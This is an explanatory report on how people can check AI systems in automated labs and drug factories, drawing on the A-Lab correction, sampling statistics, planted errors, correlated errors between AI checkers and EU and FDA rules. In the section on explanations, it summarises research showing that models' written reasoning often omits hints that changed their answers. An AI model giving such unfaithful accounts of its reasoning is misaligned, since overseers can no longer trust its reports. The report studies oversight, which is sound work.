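VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* describes the extra data as evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. This can't show whether the products were ordered, because an ordered compound and its disordered version can have exactly the same ingredients. Ceder's point about the aim is a reasonable defence of the experiment in automation, but a weaker one of the 41 materials, since a reader who wants to know whether a compound exists needs the best available analysis, whoever performs it.

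In 2026, *Nature* published an *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, who had re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand. Reviewers had assessed the re-analysis. The revised article is now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

| | Original version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Word in the title | "novel" | "inorganic" |
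| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Targets made | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | None | 4 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |
| Meaning of "new" | No known report of making 52 of the targets | Absent from the training data for the recipe software |

The researchers removed one compound because the training data had included it by mistake. For each of the remaining 36, they say they could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. The critics' table also covered 36 compounds, but those were the A-Lab team's original full successes, which included the two finished by hand and left out seven partial successes.

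The corrected article also states that a disordered version of a target counts as a success, and that earlier reports describe the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. This explains some of the gap between 36 successes and three. A powder with the right composition and basic structure can be a success for a laboratory testing recipes but a failure for a chemist looking for a new ordered crystal.

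The two analyses conflict outright on some samples, because the critics could explain the patterns with known compounds alone. The correction can't fully settle these cases, since the researchers re-analysed the original patterns and didn't report new measurements that might show which explanation is right.

Later accounts have made the outcome less clear. Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University, reports a 12% rate of misattribution. That rate matches the five compounds dropped from the original 41, but four of those were inconclusive and the fifth was dropped for a different reason. Gonçalves Leonel da Silva and colleagues present the A-Lab as a cautionary tale, then cite a paper with the same title and lead authors as the A-Lab paper as an example of good human validation. In PubMed Central's copy of the corrected article, the one-sentence summary above the text still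 says that the A-Lab discovered 41 novel compounds.

### Why the summary could not reveal the problem

The A-Lab's reported success rate combined two things: how often the robots made the target, and how often the analysis recognised it correctly. Suppose the analysis recognises every real success but also accepts a share f of the failures. If the robots really made t of the 58 targets, then

reported successes = t + f(58 − t)

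A reviewer who saw only "41 of 58" successes couldn't tell how many targets the robots had made. They could have made 41, with no failures counted as successes. They could also have made 24, with the analysis counting half of the failures as successes. If they made only three, as the critics believed, the analysis would have counted about 69% of the failures as successes.

The confidence scores wouldn't have helped much either. All 100 runs used versions of one trained network, so their agreement could have come from a shared mistake. The A-Lab also stopped testing recipes for a target once it recorded a success, so a false success prevented further results that might have raised doubts.

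To estimate f, someone has to test the analysis on samples whose identity they have established by another method. The samples also need to resemble the difficult cases. Lithium carbonate and manganese dioxide are quite different compounds, so software that gets their proportions right in a mixture may still fail to distinguish an ordered crystal from its disordered version.

The critics could judge the result without following the neural network's reasoning. They looked at the measured patterns, which the A-Lab team had published as graphs, and asked what else could have produced them. Only someone with the data and a good knowledge of crystals could do this. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that a knowledgeable person would have to do this work until AI could handle such disorder. Even at an hour per pattern, one person could have checked the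 41 reported successes in about a week, which seems reasonable after 17 days of robot time.

### Judges who already knew the question

A diffraction pattern gives the reviewer something specific to test. Judging whether research has answered an open question is harder, because the reviewer may not know what a good answer looks like.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers were unpublished. The papers' original authors, who already knew the answers, then graded the results.

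The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either research question. A reviewer who checked only whether the code ran and the experiments finished would have judged the work much more favorably than the original authors did.

Two cases can show that an agent can execute a project competently and still do poor research, but they are almost useless for estimating how often this happens. An agent that succeeded on three questions in four would still fail two independent questions about 6% of the time. The graders may also have preferred approaches like their own, and developers have released stronger models since July 2026. Both projects were computational, so they aren't evidence of how an agent would handle a laboratory question.

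The method is still useful for self-driving laboratories. A chemistry group could give a system a problem that the group has solved but not published, then judge the system's answer against the group's own bench results. This would be too much work for routine review, because somebody has to do the research first, but the group would learn whether its usual reviewers can recognise a poor result without knowing the answer.

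### What explanations add

Developers often respond to hidden reasoning by having the system explain itself. The AI oversight experiments described earlier give little reason to expect this to solve the problem. Explanations made no significant difference on average, and people sometimes accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable.

In two experiments from 2025, reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. People became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's uncertainty.

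Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The paper's two experiments used question answering, so the size of the effects may not carry over to laboratory review. But it makes sense that an explanation would help most when it gives the reviewer something to check. A chemist who is told "The yield should rise because the catalyst is more active" has little to check, but with a link to the raw measurement they can look for a missing peak.

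An explanation can also give a false account of how a decision was made. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving two language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The accounts that left out the hint were longer, on average, than those that mentioned it.

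Newer models have replaced both of these, so the percentages are out of date. Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the problem, because a model can often answer them without writing out any steps. When a model can solve a task only by writing out the steps, the text may follow the actual process more closely. But the experiment worked only because the researchers had planted the cause of the changed answer themselves, and a reviewer reading an ordinary laboratory log doesn't know what was left out.

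Reviewers can still test a stated reason by checking what it predicts. Suppose software recommends a bulky ligand for a Suzuki coupling and gives as its reason that the bulk speeds up the last step. A similar but smaller ligand should then give a slower reaction, which the laboratory can test. If it does, the chemist has some evidence that the chemical explanation is correct, even if the software's recommendation had a different basis.

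To learn what influenced the software, the chemist could change something the explanation didn't mention, such as the order in which the ligands are listed, and repeat the request. If the recommendation keeps changing with the order, the explanation has left out an important cause.

The ENEOS engineers retrained their controller if they couldn't explain its actions. They relied on their own understanding of the column rather than an explanation from the software. This protected them from approving behaviour that made no physical sense to them, but it could also have led them to reject a good strategy that nobody had thought of. That was probably a sensible trade-off for two valves on a column that was already running well.

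### Instruments and colleagues

People have always relied on things they couldn't fully follow. Few chemists could explain every circuit in a diffractometer, and a biologist may accept a statistician's analysis without being able to reproduce it. If responsible approval required understanding every step, most modern science could not be responsibly approved. Requiring that understanding only for AI's work would therefore be unreasonable, unless the older kinds of reliance had something that reliance on AI lacks.

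People usually trust an instrument because of its history of tests against known answers. A chemist can measure a reference powder, compare the peaks with their established positions and correct the instrument if they have shifted. The test is convincing because the reference doesn't depend on the instrument and because the chemist then uses the instrument for much the same job. The A-Lab's diffractometer could have passed such a test while the software that interpreted its patterns was wrong.

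The conditions are different for human colleagues. Gonçalves Leonel da Silva and colleagues describe trust between scientists as resting on peer review, replication and criticism, and on confidence in one another's integrity and expertise. A statistician has training that others can assess, can answer unexpected questions, and may point out that a result looks odd. They also have a reason to be careful, because a careless analysis may damage their reputation. None of this guarantees that they are right, and people have trusted confident colleagues who were badly wrong, but it gives a reviewer several ways to check.

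Some AI systems could meet the same conditions as the instrument. Software that measures the volume in a well does a narrow job that a laboratory can test thoroughly, so nobody needs to follow its calculations. An agent that interprets new materials has a broader job, and the most important samples are the least like those in its tests. It can answer questions as a colleague would, but its answers may not describe how it reached its conclusion, and it has no career that a mistake could damage.

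Software also works faster than a chemist and repeats its mistakes more consistently. A chemist who misunderstood disorder might publish a few wrong structures before another chemist noticed. The A-Lab reported more than two successes a day, and its critics found the same unsupported assumption about ordering in two thirds of the compounds they tabulated.

Past tests also justify trust in a system only while the system stays the same. A laboratory that updates its analysis software should rerun its reference samples, including some that the old version got wrong, before anyone relies on the new version's results.

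## What can be checked without reading every decision?

A laboratory that has tested its software on reference samples still has to decide how many of its ordinary records a person should read. Drug factories faced this problem earlier because the record of a single batch can run to hundreds of pages, most of which confirm that everything went to plan. Some factories now use review by exception, in which software flags records that differ from what was expected and people examine only those.

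### Reading only the exceptions

PharmTech's *Review by Exception* defines the term as the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering does. Software screens the manufacturing and quality data and shows only the critical exceptions to the people who approve the batch. A person has to look when a measurement is out of specification or the record contains some other discrepancy.

Emilee Cook, a product manager at the automation company Emerson, describes how software changed the review of exceptions at a large drug manufacturer. Quality staff used to wait for a batch to finish, run a report and log every exception by hand, which took 15 minutes or more per exception. Releasing a batch took three to four weeks. The new software detects an exception within ten minutes, records what was happening at the time and assigns a severity. A serious exception might need four signatures, including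 a manager's.

The manufacturer now releases 50–60% of its batches automatically as soon as they are complete, and the average release time has fallen from four weeks to six hours. Staff resolve most exceptions while the batch is still running. In one case, a salt feeder had stopped responding properly, so an operator had to work a valve by hand. This created more than 150 exceptions each time the plant prepared a buffer solution. Logging them at 15 minutes each would have taken over 37 hours. Staff used the alerts to help trace the cause, then changed the feeder.

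Emerson sells the software, and Cook doesn't name the manufacturer. Her figures also measure only speed, not whether the automatic releases let through more bad batches than the old method did. OSIsoft, another software supplier, names its customer, Sanofi Genzyme, in a summary. Sanofi Genzyme completed more than 28,000 batch records from 2014 onwards, and the system reviewed over 24,000 of them without a person. People still checked manually entered critical values and any events the software flagged. The company saved over 11,000 hours, or about 27 minutes for each automatically reviewed record.

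Review by exception depends on a validated process, meaning one that the manufacturer has shown to produce good batches when it stays within certain limits. A record without exceptions then shows that the new batch resembles the earlier good ones. If the manufacturer hasn't tested whether staying within the limits produces good batches, the record shows only that the measurements stayed within them.

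A self-driving laboratory can't treat every unfamiliar result as an exception, but it can treat instrument problems that way. *PACE-SIMS* (2026) describes an AI agent running secondary ion mass spectrometry, which fires ions at a surface and identifies the fragments that come off. At each checkpoint, numerical criteria determine whether the agent accepts a measurement, corrects a setting, repeats the measurement or calls the operator. When the ion gun cut out during one measurement, the agent marked the result invalid and measured again at a spare location.

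The agent didn't need a person for this, because a failed ion gun is a fault whatever the sample contains. But a system that can discard measurements could also discard a valid but unexpected result. The laboratory should keep the rejected measurements and the reason for each rejection so a reviewer can look for a pattern.

### Releasing a batch without testing the finished product

Real-time release testing replaces some tests on the finished product with measurements made during production. This changes the evidence in the record, whereas review by exception changes who reads it. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on Real Time Release Testing* (2012) gives the example of the amount of drug in a tablet. To determine this, a manufacturer could measure the purity and particle size of the drug, use near-infrared light to check that the powder is evenly blended, and weigh the tablets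 as the press makes them.

If the blend is 10% drug and a tablet weighs 200 milligrams, the tablet should contain 20 milligrams of the drug. But if the drug separates from the rest of the powder on its way to the press, tablets could contain different amounts of it even when the blend and the weight both look right. The manufacturer therefore has to show that its measurements predict the results of the ordinary tests, which includes, where applicable, running both methods side by side at commercial scale. Regulators must approve the arrangement before the manufacturer relies on it.

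The European Commission's *Annex 17* (2018) doesn't let a manufacturer that has replaced finished-product testing with real-time testing go back to the old test because the real-time results are failing or heading towards failure. The manufacturer has to investigate and take the findings into account in deciding whether to release the batch. It also needs a contingency plan for broken sensors, and in that case the plan may include testing the finished product for a while.

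Process measurements can be better evidence than a final test, for example when checking sterility. Suppose one vial in a thousand is contaminated and the manufacturer tests 20. The chance that the sample includes a contaminated vial is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. Even if it does, the test may not detect the contamination, because some microorganisms don't grow in the culture medium. A record of the steriliser's temperature, pressure and time covers the whole load.

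The European Commission allows manufacturers to release some sterilised products based on such records if at least two independent systems check them. These can be two people, or a person and a validated computer system. Manufacturers can't use a passed sterility test to justify releasing a batch that fails this check.

### Random sampling

Automatic review can find only the faults that somebody wrote a rule for. To estimate how many other faults get through, a company can have a person read a random sample of the unread records in full.

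If a share p of all records is faulty, the chance that n independently chosen records are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of clean records needed for 95% confidence that the fault rate is below p:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The last column uses the 27 minutes or so that Sanofi Genzyme saved on each record.

| Fault rate to rule out | Clean records needed | Reading time |
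|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 27 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 137 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,373 hours |

Reading 299 of the 24,000 records would use little more than 1% of the time saved, which is little time to spend finding out whether the automatic review works. Ruling out a fault rate of 0.1% would take ten times as long. The table's figures also apply only if the sample contains no faults. One fault in 299 records would leave a rate of up to about 1.6% plausible.

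The formula is easy to misuse when faults come in clusters. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 plates of 60 mixtures, and one whole plate is wrong, so 1% of the mixtures are faulty. A reviewer who checks all 300 mixtures on five randomly chosen plates has only a 5% chance of including the bad plate. Choosing 300 mixtures at random from all the plates raises the chance of including a faulty one to about 95%, and taking three from every plate makes it certain.

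Spreading the sample out doesn't protect the laboratory against a later cluster of errors. A clean sample from March can't reveal a contaminated reagent delivered in April. In a self-driving laboratory, such a fault can also affect experiments that were carried out correctly. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for liquid-handling robots, points out that a run can fail without an error message and feed bad data to the model that chooses the next experiments.

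Changes to the system cause a similar problem. If a laboratory updates its software every month and reads 100 clean records from each version, it can be 95% confident that each version's fault rate is below about 3%. Three months give 300 clean records, but together they describe the average of three versions, and the newest could be much worse than the others. Small changes within a version are also hard to catch. Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues warn in *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2025) that periodic sampling may miss subtle shifts in a process that continuous measurement could detect.

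Sampling is least useful against a single catastrophic error. A laboratory would need 29,956 runs without an accident to be 95% confident that accidents happen less than once in 10,000 runs, and few laboratories will ever do that many under the same conditions. If people read one record in ten, they have only a one-in-ten chance of reading the record that shows the error, and they may not read it until after the accident.

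The calculation so far assumes that the person reading a record finds any fault in it. If reviewers find only 70% of faults, 299 apparently clean records rule out a fault rate of about 1.4%, and ruling out 1% takes 427 records. To make this correction, the laboratory has to know what share of faults its reviewers find.

### Planted errors

Airports test their baggage screeners with systems that add a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Many countries require this. Real threats are rare, so the added images give screeners something to find, and airports can identify the screeners who miss too many.

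A laboratory could similarly plant faulty protocols. Suppose it adds 20 to the thousand in the earlier example, and the reviewer catches 14 of them (70%) and also finds 7 real faults. If real faults are about as hard to spot as planted ones, there were probably 7/0.7 = 10 real faults and the reviewer approved 3 of them, which no one could tell from the approved records alone.

Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who catches 14 of them could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%. If the reviewer catches 70 out of 100, the range narrows to about 60–78%. A score of 14 out of 20 is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer is worse than one who caught 16.

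Planted errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues studied the visual artefacts and implausible combinations that can make a projected threat look wrong. A screener who learns to recognise these may score well without getting better at finding bombs. In a laboratory, planting an obviously absurd volume would inflate the reviewer's score in the same way. The score may also be too high because people find errors more readily when they are common, and adding 20 planted errors to a queue with 10 real ones triples the number.

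A projected gun exists only on the screen, so missing it puts no weapon on the aircraft. A planted protocol is more dangerous because a robot could carry it out. If a reviewer approves a protocol with ten times too much enzyme and the label marking it as a test gets lost, the laboratory may waste a sample. A planted fault in heat or pressure could do more harm. In either case, the results could then mislead the software that plans the next round.

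The safest approach is to plant errors in copies that can't reach the equipment. If a realistic test requires the real queue, the program that sends jobs to the robot should keep its own list of planted protocols and block them even if the reviewer approves them. The laboratory should first test that block with a harmless protocol. A drug manufacturer should never plant errors in real batch records, because those records have to be true.

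### How AutoLabs checks its own protocols

Software can also look for errors before a reviewer sees the work. AutoLabs, the system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a scientist's description into instructions for a robot, does this with two kinds of self-check. In a guided check, a language model looks for one known type of mistake at a time, such as using the wrong set of vials. In an unguided check, the model receives the whole protocol and conversation and is told to correct any errors, for up to five rounds.

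*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 configurations on five experiments, with ten runs each. The experiments ranged from preparing eight calibration samples to a timed study of four reactions. The configurations differed in whether they used one agent or several, which language models they used, whether they had calculation tools, and which self-check they ran, if any.

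| | Guided checks | Unguided checks |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right steps | Better | Worse, with extra steps for adding water |
| Calculating chemical amounts | Helped less | Error fell by 37% in one group of configurations and by over half in the others |

The extra water steps often left the right total in the vial, so they wasted the robot's time more than they damaged the chemistry. The comparison is flawed, though, because the unguided checks always used a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, even when the agents they were checking did not. Some of the improvement in the amounts probably came from that model being better at arithmetic, regardless of the style of the check. The models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, are also old for late 2026, and newer ones may make fewer errors of both kinds.

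Agents sometimes got wrong results even with a correct tool. One program could work out a solution's concentration from its name, but an agent asked it about "ammonia" when the bottle held 28% ammonia, so the resulting amounts were wrong. In other cases the agents lacked information. When the description left out a final cooling step, the protocols omitted it about half the time, but they almost always included it when the scientist had asked for it. During these tests, agents that asked questions were told only to use their best judgement.

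A systems engineer who worked with AutoLabs improved the results in most of the experiments but missed some errors, including omitted stirring commands and one that wrongly set the stirring speed to zero. Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that such details are easy to overlook when an expert is concentrating on the chemicals. People without chemical expertise sometimes made the protocols worse by answering the agents' questions badly. The study had only one expert, so it can't show how often experts would miss such errors. However, a program could easily check that every heated plate has a stirring speed.

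In the laboratory's announcement, Panapitiya claims that AutoLabs translated the experiments successfully in every instance. The robot's software loaded the instructions for the first four experiments every time and had occasional trouble with the fifth. The physical robot fully executed two of the five, R&D World reported in July 2026. For the other three, the evidence is more about the instructions than about what happened in the vials.

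### When one AI checks another

If a laboratory uses two AI systems that each miss 10% of faults, and their misses are independent, only 1% of faults will get past both. But if the second system misses half of the faults that the first missed, 5% will get past both. Adding the second system then halves the number of missed faults, rather than cutting it by 90% as the laboratory would expect if it assumed independence.

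For two checkers that each miss a share m of faults, with a correlation r between their misses, the share that passes both is

m² + r × m(1 − m)

| Correlation between misses | Faults that pass both checks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.44 | 5% |
| 0.77 | 7.9% |
| 1 | 10% |

Research on language models suggests that it is unsafe to assume their errors are independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies, so buying the two best systems on the market may not provide much independence.

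Kim and colleagues also showed that when one model grades another, it marks a wrong answer as correct if both made the same mistake, so it overrates models weaker than itself. The grader also marks down stronger models for correct answers to questions it got wrong.

More recent results are at least as discouraging. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. These correlations are between the sizes of errors in probability forecasts, so they can't be used directly in the formula for missed faults, but the table shows how little a second checker would add if its misses were that strongly correlated with the first checker's. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer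 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%.

At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, though, so the disagreements contained useful information that was lost in the vote. A laboratory could send a protocol to a person whenever its checkers disagree, whatever the vote. This would still miss the faults that every checker misses, and with 15 checkers the person might have many disagreements to read.

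A second review by the same model can add findings. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reviews by one model shared 52.2% of their combined findings, so nearly half appeared in only one of the reviews being compared. This is a reason to run a check twice when it takes few resources. The figure doesn't estimate how many faults both reviews missed.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models as reviewers of scientific manuscripts with known errors. It judged them useful for generating comments under human oversight but unsuitable for scoring papers, screening them or checking figures. Telling the models to verify claims took little effort and was worth doing, but it didn't solve the problem. The paper also suggests two different models might review better together than either alone, even if one is poor at checking numbers.

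None of these studies measured how often two AI checkers miss the same fault in a laboratory protocol. A laboratory could measure this by testing both checkers on the same 100 planted errors. If each checker misses 10, and 5 of those are the same errors, then the pair misses 5% of the errors. These numbers are small, so the laboratory should repeat the test before relying on the result.

### Measuring with a separate instrument

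A physical measurement can avoid the errors that AI checkers share because it doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. A microlitre of water weighs about a milligram, so if a robot reports adding 20 microlitres of water to a vial but a balance shows a gain of only 2 milligrams, something went wrong, even if every AI checker accepted the robot's log.

The balance can't detect a mistake in the planned amount. If the protocol specifies 20 microlitres when it should specify 2, and the robot adds 20, the weight will match the protocol and the error will pass. *AEGIS* treats a scientific mistake in the protocol and a failure by the robot as separate risks. A laboratory with a better balance still needs a person or another program to check the planned amount against the purpose of the experiment.

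Drug manufacturers check the in-line sensors used in real-time release in much the same way. *Process Analytical Technology Tools for Monitoring Pharmaceutical Unit Operations* (2021) describes a study by Wahl and colleagues in which a near-infrared probe measured the drug content of the powder entering a tablet press. The researchers measured it separately with a spectrometer that uses ultraviolet and visible light, and the results agreed. A statistical model converts the near-infrared spectrum into a drug content, so a separate method is a good way to check the model for errors.

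A second measurement adds more when it shares fewer steps with the first. The Toronto researchers analysed their instrument's peaks separately, which could catch a mistake in the agent's interpretation, but they started from the same signal. A second injection would also have tested the sampling, and a different kind of instrument could have revealed a compound that the first couldn't distinguish. Even two different instruments can give the same wrong answer if staff calibrated both with the same mislabelled bottle. A second measurement also has to address the disputed claim, which the A-Lab's extra data on ingredients didn't.

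Separate measurements take time and sometimes use up the sample, but a laboratory doesn't need to make one for every sample. If a second instrument takes ten minutes per sample, checking 59 samples chosen at random takes about ten hours. If the two methods agree on all 59, the laboratory can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 5% of samples of that kind, at least until someone changes the software or the chemistry.

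## What does the law require of human review, and who answers for it?

US drug regulations require people to approve the documents a factory works from, and in 2026 regulators applied that duty to documents that AI had written.

The case involved Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan company that made homeopathic products for conditions such as shingles and genital herpes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected it in October 2025 and sent a warning letter in April 2026. According to FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company had used AI agents to write its specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each product. It had also sold its drugs without first validating its manufacturing process. The owner replied that the AI agent had never mentioned this requirement.

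In its finding about AI, FDA objected to the company's failure to review documents drafted with AI, not to its use of AI to draft them. FDA cited a regulation that makes a drug company's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting such documents.

Most of the letter concerns more familiar failures. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the building. The company released products without testing them for microbes, relied on suppliers' certificates without checking that they were reliable, and sold two drugs that FDA had never approved. Nobody made sure that batch records were reviewed before release. FDA would have had good grounds for a warning letter even if the owner had written every document by hand, so the case is poor evidence that AI makes manufacturing worse, but much better evidence of who FDA holds responsible when a company uses AI.

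If the owner had signed every document, the drugs would still have come from an unvalidated process. The AI had left something out, and even a careful reader can overlook a missing step if they don't already know it should be there. In *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), the lawyer Kalie Richardson said the issues sounded so rudimentary that nobody at the company knew enough to see the AI was wrong.

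If Purolea restarts production, FDA wants an authorised member of its quality unit to review and clear anything an AI agent produces. FDA also told the company to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation. The consultant probably matters more, because Purolea needs someone who knows the rules without relying on its AI agent.

### Draft rules for AI in European drug factories

European regulators have drafted rules that would settle in advance which AI models a drug factory may use, and for what. The draft, *Annex 22*, would add a chapter on AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the quality rules for making medicines. Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with inspectors from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international group of medicines inspectorates. The consultation opened in July 2025.

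The draft covers trained models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Such a model must be static, so that it doesn't keep learning while in use, and deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. Software that inspects images of vials could meet both conditions. If a manufacturer tests it on 5,000 images, the model on the production line will give the same results for those images. This makes the test repeatable, but a model that misses a certain kind of defect will keep missing it.

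The draft excludes generative AI, including large language models, from critical uses. In less critical work, a qualified person has to make sure the output is suitable. It isn't obvious how the draft would classify documents like Purolea's, because writing a specification doesn't directly affect the product, but a wrong specification can ruin every batch.

Under the draft, a model should also do at least as well as the process it replaces. If human inspectors find 70% of cracked vials, the model has to find at least 70%. In the opinion article *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (2026), Brian Drapeau points out that most companies have never measured how often their people make mistakes. To set the model's target, a company would first have to test its inspectors on vials whose condition it already knew.

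Under the draft, manufacturers should consider having a model return "undecided" when its confidence is very low, so that a person can look at the case. This works only if the model's confidence drops on unfamiliar inputs, which doesn't always happen.

Sachin Bhandari, a consultant, describes such a failure in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. His client used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of manufacturing deviations, and quality staff approved the ratings. The tool was trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but the client also used it at a packaging site. When it didn't find words such as "sterile", it rated the deviation low or medium, though some of these deviations were high risk. Each rating looked reasonable to the person approving it, and the problem became visible only when someone compared several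 months of ratings by site.

A simple count could have led someone to question the tool earlier. If 10% of deviations at a typical site were high risk, the chance of seeing none in 40 would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. A packaging site may have fewer serious deviations, so the count wouldn't prove the tool wrong, but it would be a good reason to reread those 40 reports. The draft calls for manufacturers to monitor whether a model's inputs still resemble the ones it was meant for, which might also have exposed the problem.

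The draft's most unusual demand applies when a person makes the final decision and the manufacturer has tested the model less thoroughly. The manufacturer should then define that person's responsibility as part of the model's intended use, and monitor the person's training and consistency as it would for any manual task. It should also keep records of the reviews, and in a critical process the person may have to check every output. Bhandari considers this harder than testing the model, because most companies have much more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

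A reviewer who approves everything is perfectly consistent, so consistency doesn't show whether reviewers catch faults either. To measure that, a company would need something like planted errors, which the draft doesn't mention.

### The reconsideration of generative AI

Many people opposed the exclusion of generative AI. EMA (2026) counted about 1,300 comments on the draft. According to Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, EMA's Brendan Cuddy told a conference in April that many commenters didn't want a categorical ban on particular technologies and preferred rules based on what a company uses the AI for and how it controls the risks.

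EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to hear from experts about possible safeguards. In *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked how much human oversight a company still needs once it has installed automatic guardrails, and whether that oversight is enough to ensure accuracy and accountability. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

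Drapeau gives several reasons why language models fit the draft badly. A manufacturer can't show that its test questions were absent from training data it has never seen. The supplier may change the model without the manufacturer noticing. A language model can also give a false answer with no sign of low confidence, so it may not answer "undecided" when it should. These are serious objections to validating the model alone. Drapeau would instead test the person and the model together.

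No final text of Annex 22 had appeared by early November 2026, and Pharmaceutical Online still described it as a consultation draft on 4 November. In February, EMA had expected to publish the final text by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, gave early 2027. The exclusion is therefore the regulators' published position but not yet a rule, and it may change.

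### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers many more industries than the drug rules, but it says less about testing the reviewer. Article 14 requires the providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people doing this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect unexpected behaviour;
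- interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias;
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Purolea's owner had the authority but would not have met the competence requirement.

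The two articles cover most of what a person needs for effective oversight, but they barely address motives, such as a reward for quick approval. Asking people to stay aware of automation bias is also a weak protection, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions didn't prevent it. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 14 has no similar rule for factories.

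All of this applies only to high-risk systems. An AI system in a factory can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, or because the Act lists its use as high-risk.

| System | Position under the Act | Start of high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI that stops a machine when someone comes too close | High-risk if the machine or component needs an outside assessment, subject to the machinery change described below | 2 August 2028 |
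| AI safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or water | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance | Usually high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that only reduces a distillation column's steam use | Probably not high-risk, unless it counts as a safety component | None |
| AI developed and used solely for scientific research | Outside the Act | None |

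Some companies might not expect the entry on monitoring workers to apply to them. If a drug manufacturer used AI to score its reviewers' consistency to meet Annex 22, the scoring software could itself be high-risk.

The dates come from the 2026 Omnibus, a law that postponed several of the Act's duties. IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026) lists them as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. It may also become clearer which systems count as high-risk, because the European Commission was consulting on guidelines for this in September 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

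Most self-driving laboratories will probably never have to comply with Article 14. The Act exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, whether at a university or in a company. It also exempts research and testing on an AI system before it goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A general-purpose language model isn't built solely for research, so a laboratory that buys one may not be able to claim the research exemption for it. But choosing the next catalyst to test isn't one of the Act's high-risk uses anyway.

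The exemption could end if the company later made the same software part of a production reactor's safety system. The exemption never removes the laboratory's other duties, such as protecting its staff from chemicals.

### What the supervisor of a mobile machine may do

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) has a much more specific rule. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers, among other things, autonomous mobile machinery, which travels and works without constant interaction with an operator, such as a driverless vehicle that carries drums of solvent around a factory.

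Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person oversee it remotely. The supervisor may use it only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and into a safe state. These commands must work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movements and working area, directly or through a device such as a camera, and the machine's protective devices are operating. The machine must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what it is doing and warn of dangers that need a response. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

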